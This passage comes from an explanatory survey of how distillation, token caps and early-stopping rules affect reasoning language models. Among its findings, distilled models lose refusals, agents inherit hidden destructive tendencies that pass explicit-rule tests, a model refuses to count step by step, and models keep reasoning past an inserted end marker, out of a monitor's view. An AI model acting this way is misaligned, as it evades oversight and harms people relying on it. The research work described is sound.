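Luo and colleagues blame the length of the answers, because small error rates add up over many steps, as they did over KataGo's moves in endgames. On simple arithmetic, one model's answers grew from about 600 to 3,600 tokens while its accuracy dropped by 30%. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the training changed more than the length of the answers.

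*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) concluded that models with up to 3 billion weights don't consistently benefit from long reasoning or from larger teachers. Kajitsuka and colleagues repeated some of these experiments and also compared the students with their scores before distillation, which the earlier work hadn't done. In most cases, distillation had made the student worse at mathematics, so the earlier experiments had mainly compared how much different kinds of distillation harmed the students. Distillation usually helped on 15 other reasoning tasks, chosen because the teachers scored over 30 points higher than the students. On those tasks, when one teacher was much better than the other, the better teacher's students did at least as well as the other's.

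A student's reasoning may also influence its answer differently than its teacher's reasoning does. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that one student of DeepSeek-R1 largely settled in the first sentence of its reasoning whether to refuse a request, while GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, decided more gradually. The paper suggests that distillation may copy the form of deliberation without its full function, but the two models differ in many other ways.

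### What further training can erase

Most student models already work when distillation begins, and training them on mathematics can damage their existing abilities. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with the chat models they were built from. Models distilled from a stronger teacher resisted 20% of attempts to get harmful answers, down from 80% before distillation.

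Kini and colleagues also tested models fine-tuned on written-out reasoning, a closely related method. These models became more likely to produce toxic text, even when told not to. On factual questions about 2023, they refused 74% of the time and gave almost no answers that matched the expected wording exactly.

Some loss of safety was predictable, because developers usually train these models for correct reasoning and include nothing to preserve their refusals. The type of damage was harder to predict, since one method made models give harmful answers and the other made them refuse harmless questions. The measured loss also depends on the test. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) found that models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 were only 2.17% less accurate than their base models at identifying risky content, which is a different skill from refusing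 to write it.

Fine-tuning can also remove a model's reasoning. A company that adapts a reasoning model to its own field can save money by training on questions and answers alone, without written-out reasoning. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) trained four models this way on chemistry questions. Two of them stopped producing any usable reasoning on chemistry, but their accuracy there rose to 50–57%, so a company that checked only the answers would have seen an improvement.

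The damage showed up on other tasks. On the GSM8K word problems, one of these models, Qwen3-8B, still reasoned before 60% of its answers and got 98% of those right. Its overall accuracy was 80%, so it must have been right on only about half of the problems it answered without reasoning.

The loss rewards a model for going straight to the answer, which makes this failure predictable and suggests a repair. Some training formats put an empty reasoning section before each answer, and excluding that section from the loss preserved much more of the reasoning in most of the models. But Twist and colleagues could not have predicted which format would do the most harm. Qwen3-8B kept more of its reasoning on GSM8K when the training data had no reasoning section, while a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 kept more when the section was present but empty. Training on reasoning written by another model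 worked well for three of the four models, but the fourth, Olmo-3-7B, gave complete reasoning in only 22% of its GSM8K answers.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The discovery that surprised researchers most is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the experiment:

1. The researchers tell the teacher that it loves cats.
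2. They ask it to continue lists of random numbers and discard any reply that contains anything else.
3. They train a student on the remaining lists, without mentioning cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues found this transfer when the teacher and student started as the same model, but not when they started from different ones. A toy example shows why the starting point matters. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, both zero. Its answers about numbers depend on a + b, and its preference for cats depends on a. A developer makes the teacher prefer cats by raising a to 1, which also raises a + b to 1. A student that starts at zero and trains only on the teacher's number answers will raise both weights equally and match those answers at a = b = 0.5, acquiring half of the preference for cats. A student whose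 preference depended on a third weight instead would acquire none of it.

In real models, the connection between numbers and animals seems to be largely accidental. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, added the same random noise to the weights of teacher and student. If the trait passed through meaningful associations, the noise should have weakened the effect, but it made the effect 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites evidence that most of the signal is in a small number of tokens, which occur where teachers with different traits would choose different numbers.

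Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that the two models don't strictly need to share their starting weights, although Hadley and Gultepe argue that they must. They compared students of biased teachers with control students that had learned from an unbiased model's numbers. When a small model taught a copy of itself, 97% of the students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any control did, and the median increase in the animal's probability among those students was 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, the figures were 19% and 0.8 percentage points.

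The preference passed more easily when students learned from the teacher's probabilities, transferring in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. However, those probabilities cover every possible next token, including the names of animals, so the data were more related to the preference than they seemed. Removing those names from the loss sharply reduced the effect.

It is unclear how much of this would occur in practice. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights of a 7-billion-weight model instead of a small added set, although Tang and colleagues produced it by training all the weights of a much smaller model. The effect also depended on the system prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training and in 13% with no system prompt, compared with 9% before training.

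Weaker evidence suggests that abilities pass the same way. Mansurov and colleagues trained a teacher on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, then trained a student on lists of numbers the teacher generated. The student scored 29.8% on GPQA, compared with 28.3% for a student of an ordinary teacher, a difference of about three questions. The difference was nearly nine points on an easier science test, but another family of models showed almost no gains.

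*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) examines models that carry out tasks on a computer. Student models distilled from an unsafe teacher model became more likely to take a destructive action when their instructions were ambiguous, although their training data showed no sign of this behavior. They still mostly obeyed explicit prohibitions, so a test that only checked whether they followed clear rules would probably have missed the change.

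## Cutting a chain of thought at a fixed length

Companies also save computation by limiting how much a language model writes before it answers. The simplest limit is a token budget, which caps the number of tokens in the chain of thought. When the model reaches the cap, the software ends the reasoning and makes the model answer from what it has written. The reference computation is the chain of thought the model would have written without the cap, and the justifying assumption is that the part cut off would not have improved the answer.

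A cap on chain-of-thought length that the model doesn't know about is a conditional shortcut. It can cause failures only in runs that hit the cap, and software can log those runs. Telling or training a model to be brief is a global shortcut, because it can affect every run.

### What written reasoning adds

The design of the transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, suggests that a cap will harm questions that need many steps in sequence. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, so one with 40 layers can do roughly 40 steps in a row, however long the question is. Each layer does a lot of work in parallel, but that doesn't help with a 1,000-step calculation in which each step needs the result of the one before. Writing down an intermediate result gets around this limit, because the new token becomes part of the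 input and the next pass adds another 40 steps.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much a chain of thought adds to what a transformer can compute for a question of n tokens.

| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve, which probably excludes tracking a ball under five cups through a long series of swaps |
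| About log n | Slightly more at most, and probably still not whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets |
| Proportional to n | Anything that a machine with a fixed number of states can do, including tracking the ball |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps limited by some power of n |

These limits are only probable because they depend on widely believed but unproved conjectures. The positive results assume a small change to the standard design and an idealised form of attention, the mechanism that fetches information from earlier tokens.

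Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved under similar assumptions that there is no point beyond which extra tokens stop adding power. For example, n^1.1 tokens are enough to solve some problems that no fixed multiple of n tokens can solve. The proof shows that such problems exist but doesn't give a familiar example.

### Parity

Parity is the problem of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s. A model can solve it by writing, after each bit, whether the count so far is odd or even.

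| Bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count so far | odd | odd | even | even | odd | even | even | odd |

The correct answer is "odd". If a cap ends the reasoning after four bits, the last result written is "even". Of the 16 possible combinations of the other four bits, eight make the total odd and eight make it even, so the written reasoning doesn't indicate the answer. The model can still see those four bits in the question and may be able to combine them in its final pass. With 400 bits left, it would probably have to guess.

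Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, proved that the reasoning for parity must grow in proportion to the string. They assumed hard attention, in which each attention head (a unit that looks up earlier tokens) reads only the single position with the highest score. The proof has three steps:

1. One can fix some of the bits so that they capture the heads' attention. Every value in the network then depends on only a few of the remaining bits.
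2. Each written token therefore depends on only a few bits too. If the reasoning is short compared with the string, fixing those bits determines all of the reasoning and the answer, and still leaves some bits free.
3. Flipping a free bit changes the parity but not the model's answer, so the model is wrong on one of the two strings.

The price cache failed for the same reason. It treated two inputs as identical when they needed different answers. Amiri and colleagues proved similar bounds for multiplying numbers, finding a median, and finding a path through a graph.

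These are worst-case results, and deployed models use softmax attention, which averages over many positions. Amiri and colleagues note that some theoretical transformers can compute parity without written reasoning, but trained ones consistently fail to learn it for long strings.

Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Reasoning*, used a different simplification, which limits how much information can pass from one part of the input to the rest while the model produces a token. Parity is easy under this limit because the only information needed from the first part of the string is a single bit, odd or even. Deciding whether the 1s outnumber the 0s is hard because it requires the count. Under both theories, path finding needs reasoning that grows with the number of links, but they differ on parity, so a list of at-risk tasks based on only one theory could get parity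 wrong. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey of such results, call relating them to the behaviour of trained models a central challenge for the field.

### Testing the prediction on trained models

Amiri and colleagues trained small transformers on parity for strings of up to 500 bits, using reasoning that recorded only every second result, every third, and so on. The models succeeded when they recorded at least about every third result. Replacing the results with dots helped much less, even with far more dots than bits, so the models needed the written results and not just the extra passes. When they trained models to multiply without written reasoning, the errors clustered in the middle digits of the product. The theory predicts this, because those digits are the most sensitive to changes in the two factors.

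Tomlinson and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in early 2026 on problems with up to 101 elements. Without reasoning, its accuracy fell quickly to chance as the problems grew. With reasoning, it was almost always right, and the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to problem size.

They then turned off the hidden reasoning and told the model to reason in exactly 50, 100 or 200 words. On two of the tasks, finding a path and finding two numbers that combine with a third to give a multiple of a set number, 50 and 100 words recovered only part of the lost accuracy, while 200 words were enough even for the largest problems tested. If the theory holds, 200 words would also be too few for still larger problems. The experiment worked badly for deciding whether 1s outnumber 0s, because GPT-5.2 often refused to count step by step or jumped to a wrong total.

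The theory also leaves out tools. A model that can write and run a short program can find the parity of a million bits with very little reasoning.

### Which questions need the missing part

Most questions are less demanding than parity. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) cut short the reasoning of a model with 7 billion weights on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. With the first 75% of its reasoning, the model still solved over 90% of the problems it had originally answered correctly. With half, it solved about three quarters of them, and with a quarter, nearly half. Some wrong answers also became right. One reason correct answers survive is that models often keep reasoning after they reach them. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found that 41–52% of the reasoning tokens in five models came after the model had first reached its final answer.

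Han and colleagues removed the same share of every chain of thought. A fixed cap instead leaves short chains whole and cuts the most from the longest, which models tend to write for hard problems. In *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation*, Silvestri and Cetin (2026) measured the accuracy of the model Qwen3-4B under fixed caps. In the table, Countdown is a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, and Dolci Math is a set of math problems.

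| Cap on reasoning tokens | GSM8K word problems | Countdown | MATH-500 | Dolci Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 26% | 26% | 21% | 9% |
| 512 | 83% | 60% | 45% | 11% |
| 2,048 | 94% | 77% | 81% | 17% |
| 8,192 | 95% | 85% | 91% | 34% |

With a budget of 512 tokens, the model kept 88% of its best score on the easy word problems, half on MATH-500 and a third on Dolci Math. Difficulty also matters within a single test. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports that the best budget differed by a factor of 7.5 between difficulty levels of MATH-500.

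There is less evidence about which types of question a cap affects most. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that on problems that reward step-by-step calculation, reasoning models recovered from their errors two to three times as often as ordinary chat models. On LogiQA2, a logic test that the paper classes as pattern matching, the chat models were more accurate. A cap therefore probably does more damage to long calculations, where it can stop the model after it makes a mistake but before it corrects it.

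### Unfinished reasoning that looks like inability

A test with a token cap usually counts unfinished work as a wrong answer. With a cap of 2,048 tokens, Qwen3-4B appears able to solve only 17% of Dolci Math problems, but four times the budget doubles its score. Even the doubled score may understate the model's ability, since the score was still rising steeply at the largest budget. A cap also skews comparisons between models, because models that write more hit it more often.

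Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, found that a cap of 4,096 tokens stopped 41% of one small model's runs and 37% of another's on the harder MATH-500 problems. They also compared caps on a single set of the first model's runs, and raising the cap to 16,384 tokens cut the share stopped from 44% to 11%.

Capped runs can also make long reasoning look harmful. When Zhou and colleagues sorted the runs by length, accuracy fell by about nine percentage points for every extra 512 tokens. Most of that drop came from runs that the cap had interrupted. Among runs that had ended on their own, accuracy fell by only 2.4 points in one model and 1.1 in the other.

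### Training for brevity

Developers can train a model to reason briefly by rewarding short correct answers. In the method of Han and colleagues, the model attempts each problem several times. A wrong attempt gets no length reward, and a correct attempt of length ℓ gets

δ + α(1 − δ)(ℓmax − ℓ) / (ℓmax − ℓmin)

where ℓmin and ℓmax are the lengths of the shortest and longest correct attempts at that problem, δ is a minimum reward, and α sets how much length matters. With α = 1 and δ = 0.5, correct attempts of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens get 1, 0.75 and 0.5.

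The method compares attempts at the same problem, so the model doesn't lose reward just because a hard problem needs long reasoning. However, a lucky guess after very little reasoning earns the highest reward, so the method could encourage guessing where answers are easy to guess. With this training, a model with 1.5 billion weights wrote 46% less on olympiad problems and became 4.6% more accurate. Han and colleagues say that the training also led to earlier stopping on other reasoning tests.

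Tomlinson and colleagues point out that most reasoning tests have no natural size to increase. A 46% saving on such tests therefore doesn't show whether the model would still write enough reasoning for an input ten times as long.

Another approach penalises only some of the text. *Know When to Stop* (2026) found that wrong attempts contain more unproductive self-reflection than correct ones of similar length. It proposes training models to avoid reflection that leads to wrong answers while keeping reflection that corrects errors.

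Developers can also discard attempts that are too long. *The Shape of Overthinking* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) tests this on 6,000 finished attempts at AIME problems by Qwen3-8B. Dropping attempts over 12,000 words raised accuracy among those kept from 73% to 81% on the 2024 problems and from 65% to 72% on the 2025 problems, but removed 30% and 39% of the attempts. With a limit of 8,000 words, accuracy fell to 72% and 54%. Using the same filter to choose training examples would probably remove hard problems more often than easy ones.

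Silvestri and Cetin's truncated-reasoning self-distillation trains a model to answer when its reasoning is cut short. A frozen copy of the model reasons in full and answers. The model being trained sees only the beginning of that reasoning, cut at a random point, and learns to match the probability the frozen copy gives each answer. The table shows Qwen3-4B's results on GSM8K questions before and after this training.

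| Test | Cap of 256 tokens | Cap of 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (used in training) | 55% → 86% | 95% → 94% |
| MATH-500 | 26% → 39% | 91% → 86% |
| Countdown | 44% → 44% | 85% → 83% |
| Dolci Math | 10% → 13% | 34% → 39% |

At large budgets, the share of wrong answers on MATH-500 rose from 8.6% to 13.8%, although Silvestri and Cetin call the differences at these budgets trivial. They also used scores on these tests to choose which trained model to report, so the results outside GSM8K may be somewhat inflated. Training on Dolci Math caused the largest loss, lowering the full-budget score on that dataset from 34% to 24%. On hard problems, the beginning of the reasoning often doesn't determine the answer, so this training may teach the model to guess early. The trained models did write less even without a length limit.

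### When longer reasoning goes with worse answers

A cap can also improve answers. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave models trivial counting questions with irrelevant material added. For example, they might tell a model that it has an apple and an orange, insert as many as five distracting statements about probabilities, and then ask how many fruits it has. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to 85–90% as its reasoning budget grew. When it reasoned for longer, it tended to return to the distractions. Longer reasoning did not lower accuracy on standard arithmetic tests.

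Gema and colleagues also tested models without setting how much they should write, and compared shorter and longer answers to the same question. With five distractions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest. Asking R1 for more reasoning did not produce this drop. Some of its answers may have been long because its reasoning had already gone wrong, in which case cutting them short would not have helped.

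Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, forced models to answer after every line of their reasoning. If Qwen3 had stopped at its first correct answer, its score would have risen from 58% to 92% on AIME 2025 and from 56% to 78% on GPQA. Only someone who already knows the answers could stop a model this way, and the simple stopping rules tested in the paper lowered accuracy.

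Luck may also account for part of the gain. Five independent guesses at a question with four options include the right one 76% of the time, and the average GPQA run had over 100 lines. But models lost correct answers more often on free-form questions, where lucky guesses are rarer. Zhou and colleagues forced an answer only every 512 tokens and found that perfect stopping would add about two percentage points on MATH-500.

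*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy often rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer. Zhou and colleagues explain how this can happen without any answer getting worse. For example, if three of four unfinished runs have the right answer and two of those three then finish, accuracy among the remaining runs drops from 75% to 50%.

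In a model with 7 billion weights, accuracy among unfinished runs fell by 4.4 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The runs that continued improved by 20 points, but the runs that finished and left the group were mostly correct, which lowered the average by 24.4 points. The pattern was similar in most of the other models, and continuing from a correct answer lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points on average in the one model where this was measured. Falling curves like these are therefore poor evidence that a shorter cap would help. The counting experiment with Claude Opus 4 is better evidence because the researchers varied the budget themselves.

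### Effort settings in products

When Tomlinson and colleagues ran their tests, GPT-5.2 offered four levels of reasoning effort: none, low, medium and high. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted a budget of 128 to 32,768 tokens, and Claude models accepted a budget of at least 1,024.

A low effort setting differs from a low cap. At every level except "none", GPT-5.2 wrote more for larger problems and was almost always right. Gema and colleagues found only a modest correlation between the budget they requested in the prompt and the amount a model wrote. An effort setting is therefore a global shortcut, and there may be no interruption to log. The interfaces for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reported how many reasoning tokens the model had used, but Claude's did not, so an outside tester could not see how much reasoning a lower setting had removed.

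## Stopping a chain of thought when an answer seems ready

Adaptive stopping ends each chain of thought when an answer seems ready, rather than at a fixed cap. At checkpoints during the reasoning, the software computes a signal, such as the model's confidence in a provisional answer. If the signal passes a threshold, the software inserts the marker that normally ends the reasoning, and the model answers from what it has written so far. The method relies on the assumption that reasoning past that point would not improve the answer.

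Early-exit image networks are an older version of the idea. Engineers attach small classifiers to the middle layers of a network that recognises photos. If one of them labels a photo "cat" with high confidence, the network returns that label and skips the remaining layers, so easy photos take less computation than hard ones. *TERMINATOR* (Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues, 2026) mentions a similar method for language models, CALM, which adjusts how many layers it runs for each token.

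### What each signal leaves out

Adaptive stopping is a conditional shortcut, but it saves much computation only if it stops many runs. For finding failures, knowing what information the stopping signal leaves out is therefore more useful than a log of where the rule applied, as with the depth limit in chess.

Some rules end the reasoning when the model keeps giving the same provisional answer. The software gets these answers by interrupting the reasoning, asking for an answer, and then resuming as if there had been no interruption. A rule that only compares the answers can't distinguish a model that has finished the problem from one that keeps repeating a guess. It is therefore likely to fail on questions that suggest a wrong answer before the model has done any work.

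*Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) gives an example from a model with 7 billion weights. The question gives the sine of one angle as 7/25 and asks for the cosine of another, which is −24/25. The model produced a wrong trial answer before doing any real work, and that answer stayed the same for nearly half of the reasoning. On another question, which had no answer options, the trial answers agreed perfectly but only filled the blank in a plausible format. Agreement on a wrong answer can also be harmless. On a third problem, the model kept the wrong answer 154 for its last 62 checks, or about 4,000 tokens, so stopping at the start of that stretch would have given the same final answer.

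Other rules measure confidence. DEER prompts the model for a trial answer when it writes a word such as "Wait", and stops the chain if the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities is high enough. EntroCut uses entropy, which is low when the model puts nearly all the probability on a few possible tokens. Both are likely to fail on common misconceptions, where a model can assign high probability to a wrong answer. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning models are overconfident, especially when they are wrong, and that this worsens as they reason longer. A threshold that works early in a chain may therefore accept more wrong answers later.

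*Stop When Reasoning Converges* introduces PUMA, which uses a small network to turn each reasoning step into an embedding and flag steps that closely resemble the previous one. PUMA then checks whether the trial answer is confident and stable. This method could stop a model too early when it works through a long series of similar cases, since each step resembles the last but the next case might be the exception. To reduce this risk, *Stop When Reasoning Converges* trains the network to separate steps that make progress from steps that only restate something.

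TERMINATOR uses a classifier that takes the model's internal activity after every token and predicts whether the final answer has appeared. Nagle and colleagues labelled each training example at the point where the model first derived the answer it eventually gave. If a model first got 12 and later corrected it to 15, the label marks the 15. In use, however, the classifier must make a prediction at the 12, before the model has generated the correction, so it would probably stop too early when the model corrects itself late.

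Their measurements partly support this. On MATH-500, the median exit came 6 or 7 tokens after the answer if the answer appeared in the first 70% of the reasoning. In the 7% of chains where the answer appeared later, the median exit came before it. On AIME 2025, the median exit came before the answer when the answer appeared in the last 20% of the chain, which happened in 34% of cases. But on GPQA, the median exit never came before the answer, even when the answer appeared late.

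### Ten rules on the same reasoning

Designers usually test stopping rules on different models and questions, which makes the results hard to compare. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares ten rules on five models and eight benchmarks. Each model answered every question once with full reasoning, and the researchers replayed the stored text to record where each rule would have stopped. No rule could therefore do better just by happening to get a better chain of thought. The researchers also counted the tokens spent on trial answers, which some comparisons leave out.

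The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. The factual questions come from two tests of whether models repeat or accept false statements. Dashes mark rules that weren't tested because generating a complete program at every checkpoint would have taken too much computation.

| Rule | Signal | Maths and science | Programming | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
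| No reasoning | – | 46.9% | 25.4% | 52.4% |
| Full reasoning | – | 80.2% | 42.4% | 56.9% |
| Statistical Early Exit | Uncertainty during the reasoning | 80.2% | 42.6% | 57.3% |
| EntroCut | Entropy | 70.0% | 32.3% | 45.9% |
| DEER | Confidence in a trial answer | 68.6% | 37.0% | 46.5% |
| Answer Convergence | Ten matching trial answers in a row | 65.6% | – | 53.3% |
| PUMA | Repetition, then a stable and confident trial answer | 65.1% | – | 51.7% |
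| TERMINATOR | Classifier on internal activity | 57.2% | 37.4% | 53.1% |
| CoDE-Stop | Changes in confidence | 53.2% | 31.6% | 45.5% |
| DTSR-1 | The model's rating of whether it has reasoned enough | 52.9% | 29.0% | 49.0% |
| DynaSor | Agreement among the last five trial answers | 51.9% | – | 51.0% |
| Thought Calibration | Classifier on internal activity | 30.8% | 32.3% | 49.2% |
| Best budget for each question | The answer key | 86.5% | 51.8% | 68.3% |

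For the last row, Nguyen and colleagues tried 12 budgets between 512 and 32,768 tokens and picked the smallest one that gave the right answer. Like the perfect stopping in the overthinking studies, this method requires the answer key and benefits from lucky guesses, especially on the factual questions with only two possible answers.

Statistical Early Exit kept the accuracy of full reasoning but saved few tokens. The other rules lowered accuracy in maths and science by at least ten percentage points, but these losses were unusually large. With gpt-oss-20b, PUMA lowered accuracy in maths and science from 82.4% to 79.9%, and DEER lowered it to 77.3%.

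On factual questions, seven of the ten rules did worse than answering without reasoning. EntroCut and DEER scored 45.9% and 46.5%, compared with 52.4% for direct answering, and used far more tokens. A half-finished chain may lower accuracy by raising doubts about the right answer without resolving them. But with gpt-oss-20b, all ten rules beat direct answering on the same tests, so an overseer could not have predicted the failure from the rule and question type alone.

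A statistical guarantee may not help much either. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) lists answer convergence, PUMA and TERMINATOR as having no statistical bound on the risk of a bad stop. Thought Calibration has one, because its designers choose a maximum risk and use sample questions to set a threshold that stays within it. Nguyen and colleagues set the maximum at 5%, but the rule scored 30.8% in maths and science, far below direct answering. Such bounds hold only for questions like the samples, and the researchers had trained the classifier only on mathematics, while the tests also covered science.

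Nguyen and colleagues compared savings by scoring each rule from 0 to 1 against the best budgets. Suppose a model can answer half of the questions correctly with at most 1,000 tokens each under the best budgets, but needs 4,000 under a rule. The rule scores 0.25 at that level of accuracy. It would score 0 if the model never reached that level. The rule's final score is its average over many levels. In maths and science, each model's highest score was between 0.21 and 0.41. In programming, it was below 0.15 for four of the five models.

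### Why a short check fails on programs

The poor results in programming are easier to explain from the rules' design. Rules such as DEER normally use only the first 20 tokens of a trial answer, which is enough for a number or a letter. A program often opens with standard imports and the name of a function, which look the same whether or not the model has solved the problem. When Nguyen and colleagues compared two solutions to one task, the first 20 tokens of both contained only imports and the function name, and the confidence scores began to vary only later. The information argument applies here too, with the opening of the program serving as the summary.

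DEER extends its confidence check to 100 tokens for programming, but averaging can still hide the uncertain part. Suppose 80 of the tokens are routine and have a probability of 0.999, while the 20 that contain the main idea have a probability of only 0.8. The geometric mean is about 0.956, which passes DEER's usual threshold of 0.95. A rule that scored only the tokens with more than one plausible option would avoid this dilution, but it would still accept a mistake to which the model assigned a high probability.

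### Early stops and lost answers

Nguyen and colleagues sorted the failures into three types:

- In an early stop, the rule ends the reasoning before the model has reached a reliable answer.
- In a collapse, the model reasons past a point where it would have answered correctly and never recovers.
- In an unstable chain, the forced answer changes between right and wrong at least ten times within 32 consecutive checkpoints.

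For most rules, early stops caused most of the failures on the two models examined, as the assumption behind the shortcut suggests. Collapses are the opposite problem, because a rule that waits for more evidence can miss the point at which the model has the right answer. In one example, gpt-oss-20b first reached the right answer, that options A and B were both correct. It then raised a possible exception involving trade secrets, rejected A, and never returned to that answer. Similarly, KataGo sometimes gave up a winning move when it searched for longer.

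To measure how often this happens, the researchers took each correct answer that one stopping rule had produced and checked the answers that other rules produced later in the same chain. The share of wrong later answers ranged from 0.83%, for gpt-oss-20b on competition mathematics, to 20.59%, for a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on one of the factual tests. For the distilled model, it was below 2% on all three mathematics tests.

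Much of this may be chance, because models choose their tokens partly at random. If a model has an 80% chance of answering correctly throughout its reasoning, 20% of the answers that follow a correct one will be wrong even though the extra reasoning did no harm. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also stopped chains at random points and generated eight answers at each. After they subtracted the effect of chance, the average drop in accuracy between an earlier and a later point was about 1.2 percentage points, and the largest average for any model and test was 3.6. Continuing does sometimes destroy a correct answer, but much less often than the 20.59% figure suggests.

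Reading the reasoning doesn't always reveal when an answer has become unreliable. In 14 unstable chains that were read closely, the answer switched between right and wrong 56 times, and in 23 of those switches the model's written conclusion stayed the same.

### The designers' own results

The designers of newer rules report much better results than the audit found.

| Rule | Tested by | Model | Full reasoning | With the rule |
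|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA | Its designers | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.0% | 60.2% |
| PUMA | Its designers | Qwen3-30B | 81.7% | 82.5% |
| PUMA | Nguyen and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b | 82.4% | 79.9% |
| PUMA | Nguyen and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B | 80.2% | 65.1% |
| TERMINATOR | Its designers | Qwen3-8B | 79.6% | 77.9% |
| TERMINATOR | Nguyen and colleagues | R1-Qwen3-8B | 76.6% | 28.6% |

These figures are averages over maths and science tests, except that TERMINATOR's also includes programming. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, PUMA cut tokens by an average of 26% across five models without lowering accuracy. The accuracy gain in the first row of the table came entirely from two AIME sets of 30 problems each, so it may be luck, but even equal accuracy would be a good result at that saving. On programming tasks, PUMA saved 18–19% of the tokens and lost at most 1.5 percentage points.

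Nguyen and colleagues used looser settings for PUMA, accepting a trial answer at a confidence of 0.90 instead of 0.98 and allowing its confidence to fall by 0.05 between checks instead of 0.03. These settings probably explain part of the difference, because accuracy fell by 6.5 points when PUMA's designers removed the confidence requirement completely. The models were also different.

TERMINATOR shortens reasoning most on easier mathematics. Nagle and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B kept 45% of its reasoning on MATH-500, and its accuracy fell only from 91.1% to 90.7%. On a sample of these problems, the average time per answer dropped from 33 to 14 seconds. On AIME 2025, the model kept 71% of its reasoning and its accuracy fell by five percentage points.

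The classifier has to be retrained for each model. Nguyen and colleagues retrained it only on mathematics, while the designers had used mathematics, science and programming. This difference alone is unlikely to explain the fall to 28.6%, which is close to the model's 26.9% without any reasoning. A version the designers trained only on mathematics still scored 95% on a programming test. The audit's training labels may have been worse, since its researchers identified the stopping points differently. Whatever the cause, a company can't assume that a published stopping rule will work after being rebuilt for another model.

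Stopping rules can also use more tokens than they save, because every trial answer takes tokens to generate. With one 8-billion-parameter model, DEER used about four times as many tokens on GPQA as full reasoning did. PUMA avoids most of this overhead by generating trial answers only after it detects repetition.

### Reasoning that continues after the stop

Inserting the marker that ends the reasoning doesn't always end it. In *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested DEER and DynaSor on four models and counted how often a model wrote a second end marker in the middle of its answer. This happened in 1–3% of answers from two of the models, 16–28% from a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and 23–34% from QwQ-32B. With DEER on MATH-500, the distilled model never wrote a second marker when it had ended its reasoning on its own, but it wrote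 one in about 40% of cases where DEER had removed more than 90% of the reasoning.

The text before the second marker looked like ordinary reasoning, with words such as "Wait", and tended to be longer when the rule had cut more. Its median length was 4,674 tokens when DEER stopped the distilled model on AIME problems. A monitor that read only the official reasoning section would miss this text, and counting only that section's tokens would overstate the savings.

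Koh and colleagues suspected that models attended too little to the inserted marker, so they increased that attention. On MATH-500, this stopped the behaviour in about four-fifths of the 99 affected answers. But accuracy on those 99 questions fell from 92% to 80%, which suggests that the hidden reasoning had been useful. Accuracy on the other 401 questions rose from 86% to 90%, so the overall score barely changed.

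Nguyen and colleagues also found signs of continued reasoning in nearly half of the answers Qwen3.5-4B gave after early stops, but in almost none of gpt-oss-20b's. The two models differed under the same stopping rule, so an overseer would need to test each model for this.

### What an overseer can no longer read

Stopping early may leave even a correct answer with less support. Nguyen and colleagues compared four stopping rules with full reasoning on four models and four benchmarks. They had another language model rate, from 10 to 100, how well the reasoning justified the final answer. Among correct answers, the shortened reasoning had a lower average rating than full reasoning in 63 of the 64 comparisons. On one factual test, the average for gpt-oss-20b fell from 88.8 with full reasoning to 79.0 with the stopping rule DEER and 28.7 with another, TERMINATOR.

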